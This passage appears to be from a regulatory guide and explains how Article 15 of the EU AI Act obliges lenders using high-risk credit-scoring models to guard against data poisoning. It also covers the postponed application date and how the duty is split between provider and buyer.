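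Some lenders in the European Union will have a legal duty to defend against data poisoning. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for it. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. This item therefore covers the lender's loan model if it scores individuals, but not a bank's card-fraud model.

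The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Article 15 requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe particular defences. A lender that builds its own scoring model and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider and must make sure the model complies. If it buys the model, that duty falls mainly on the supplier, who may be the only one able to inspect the training data.
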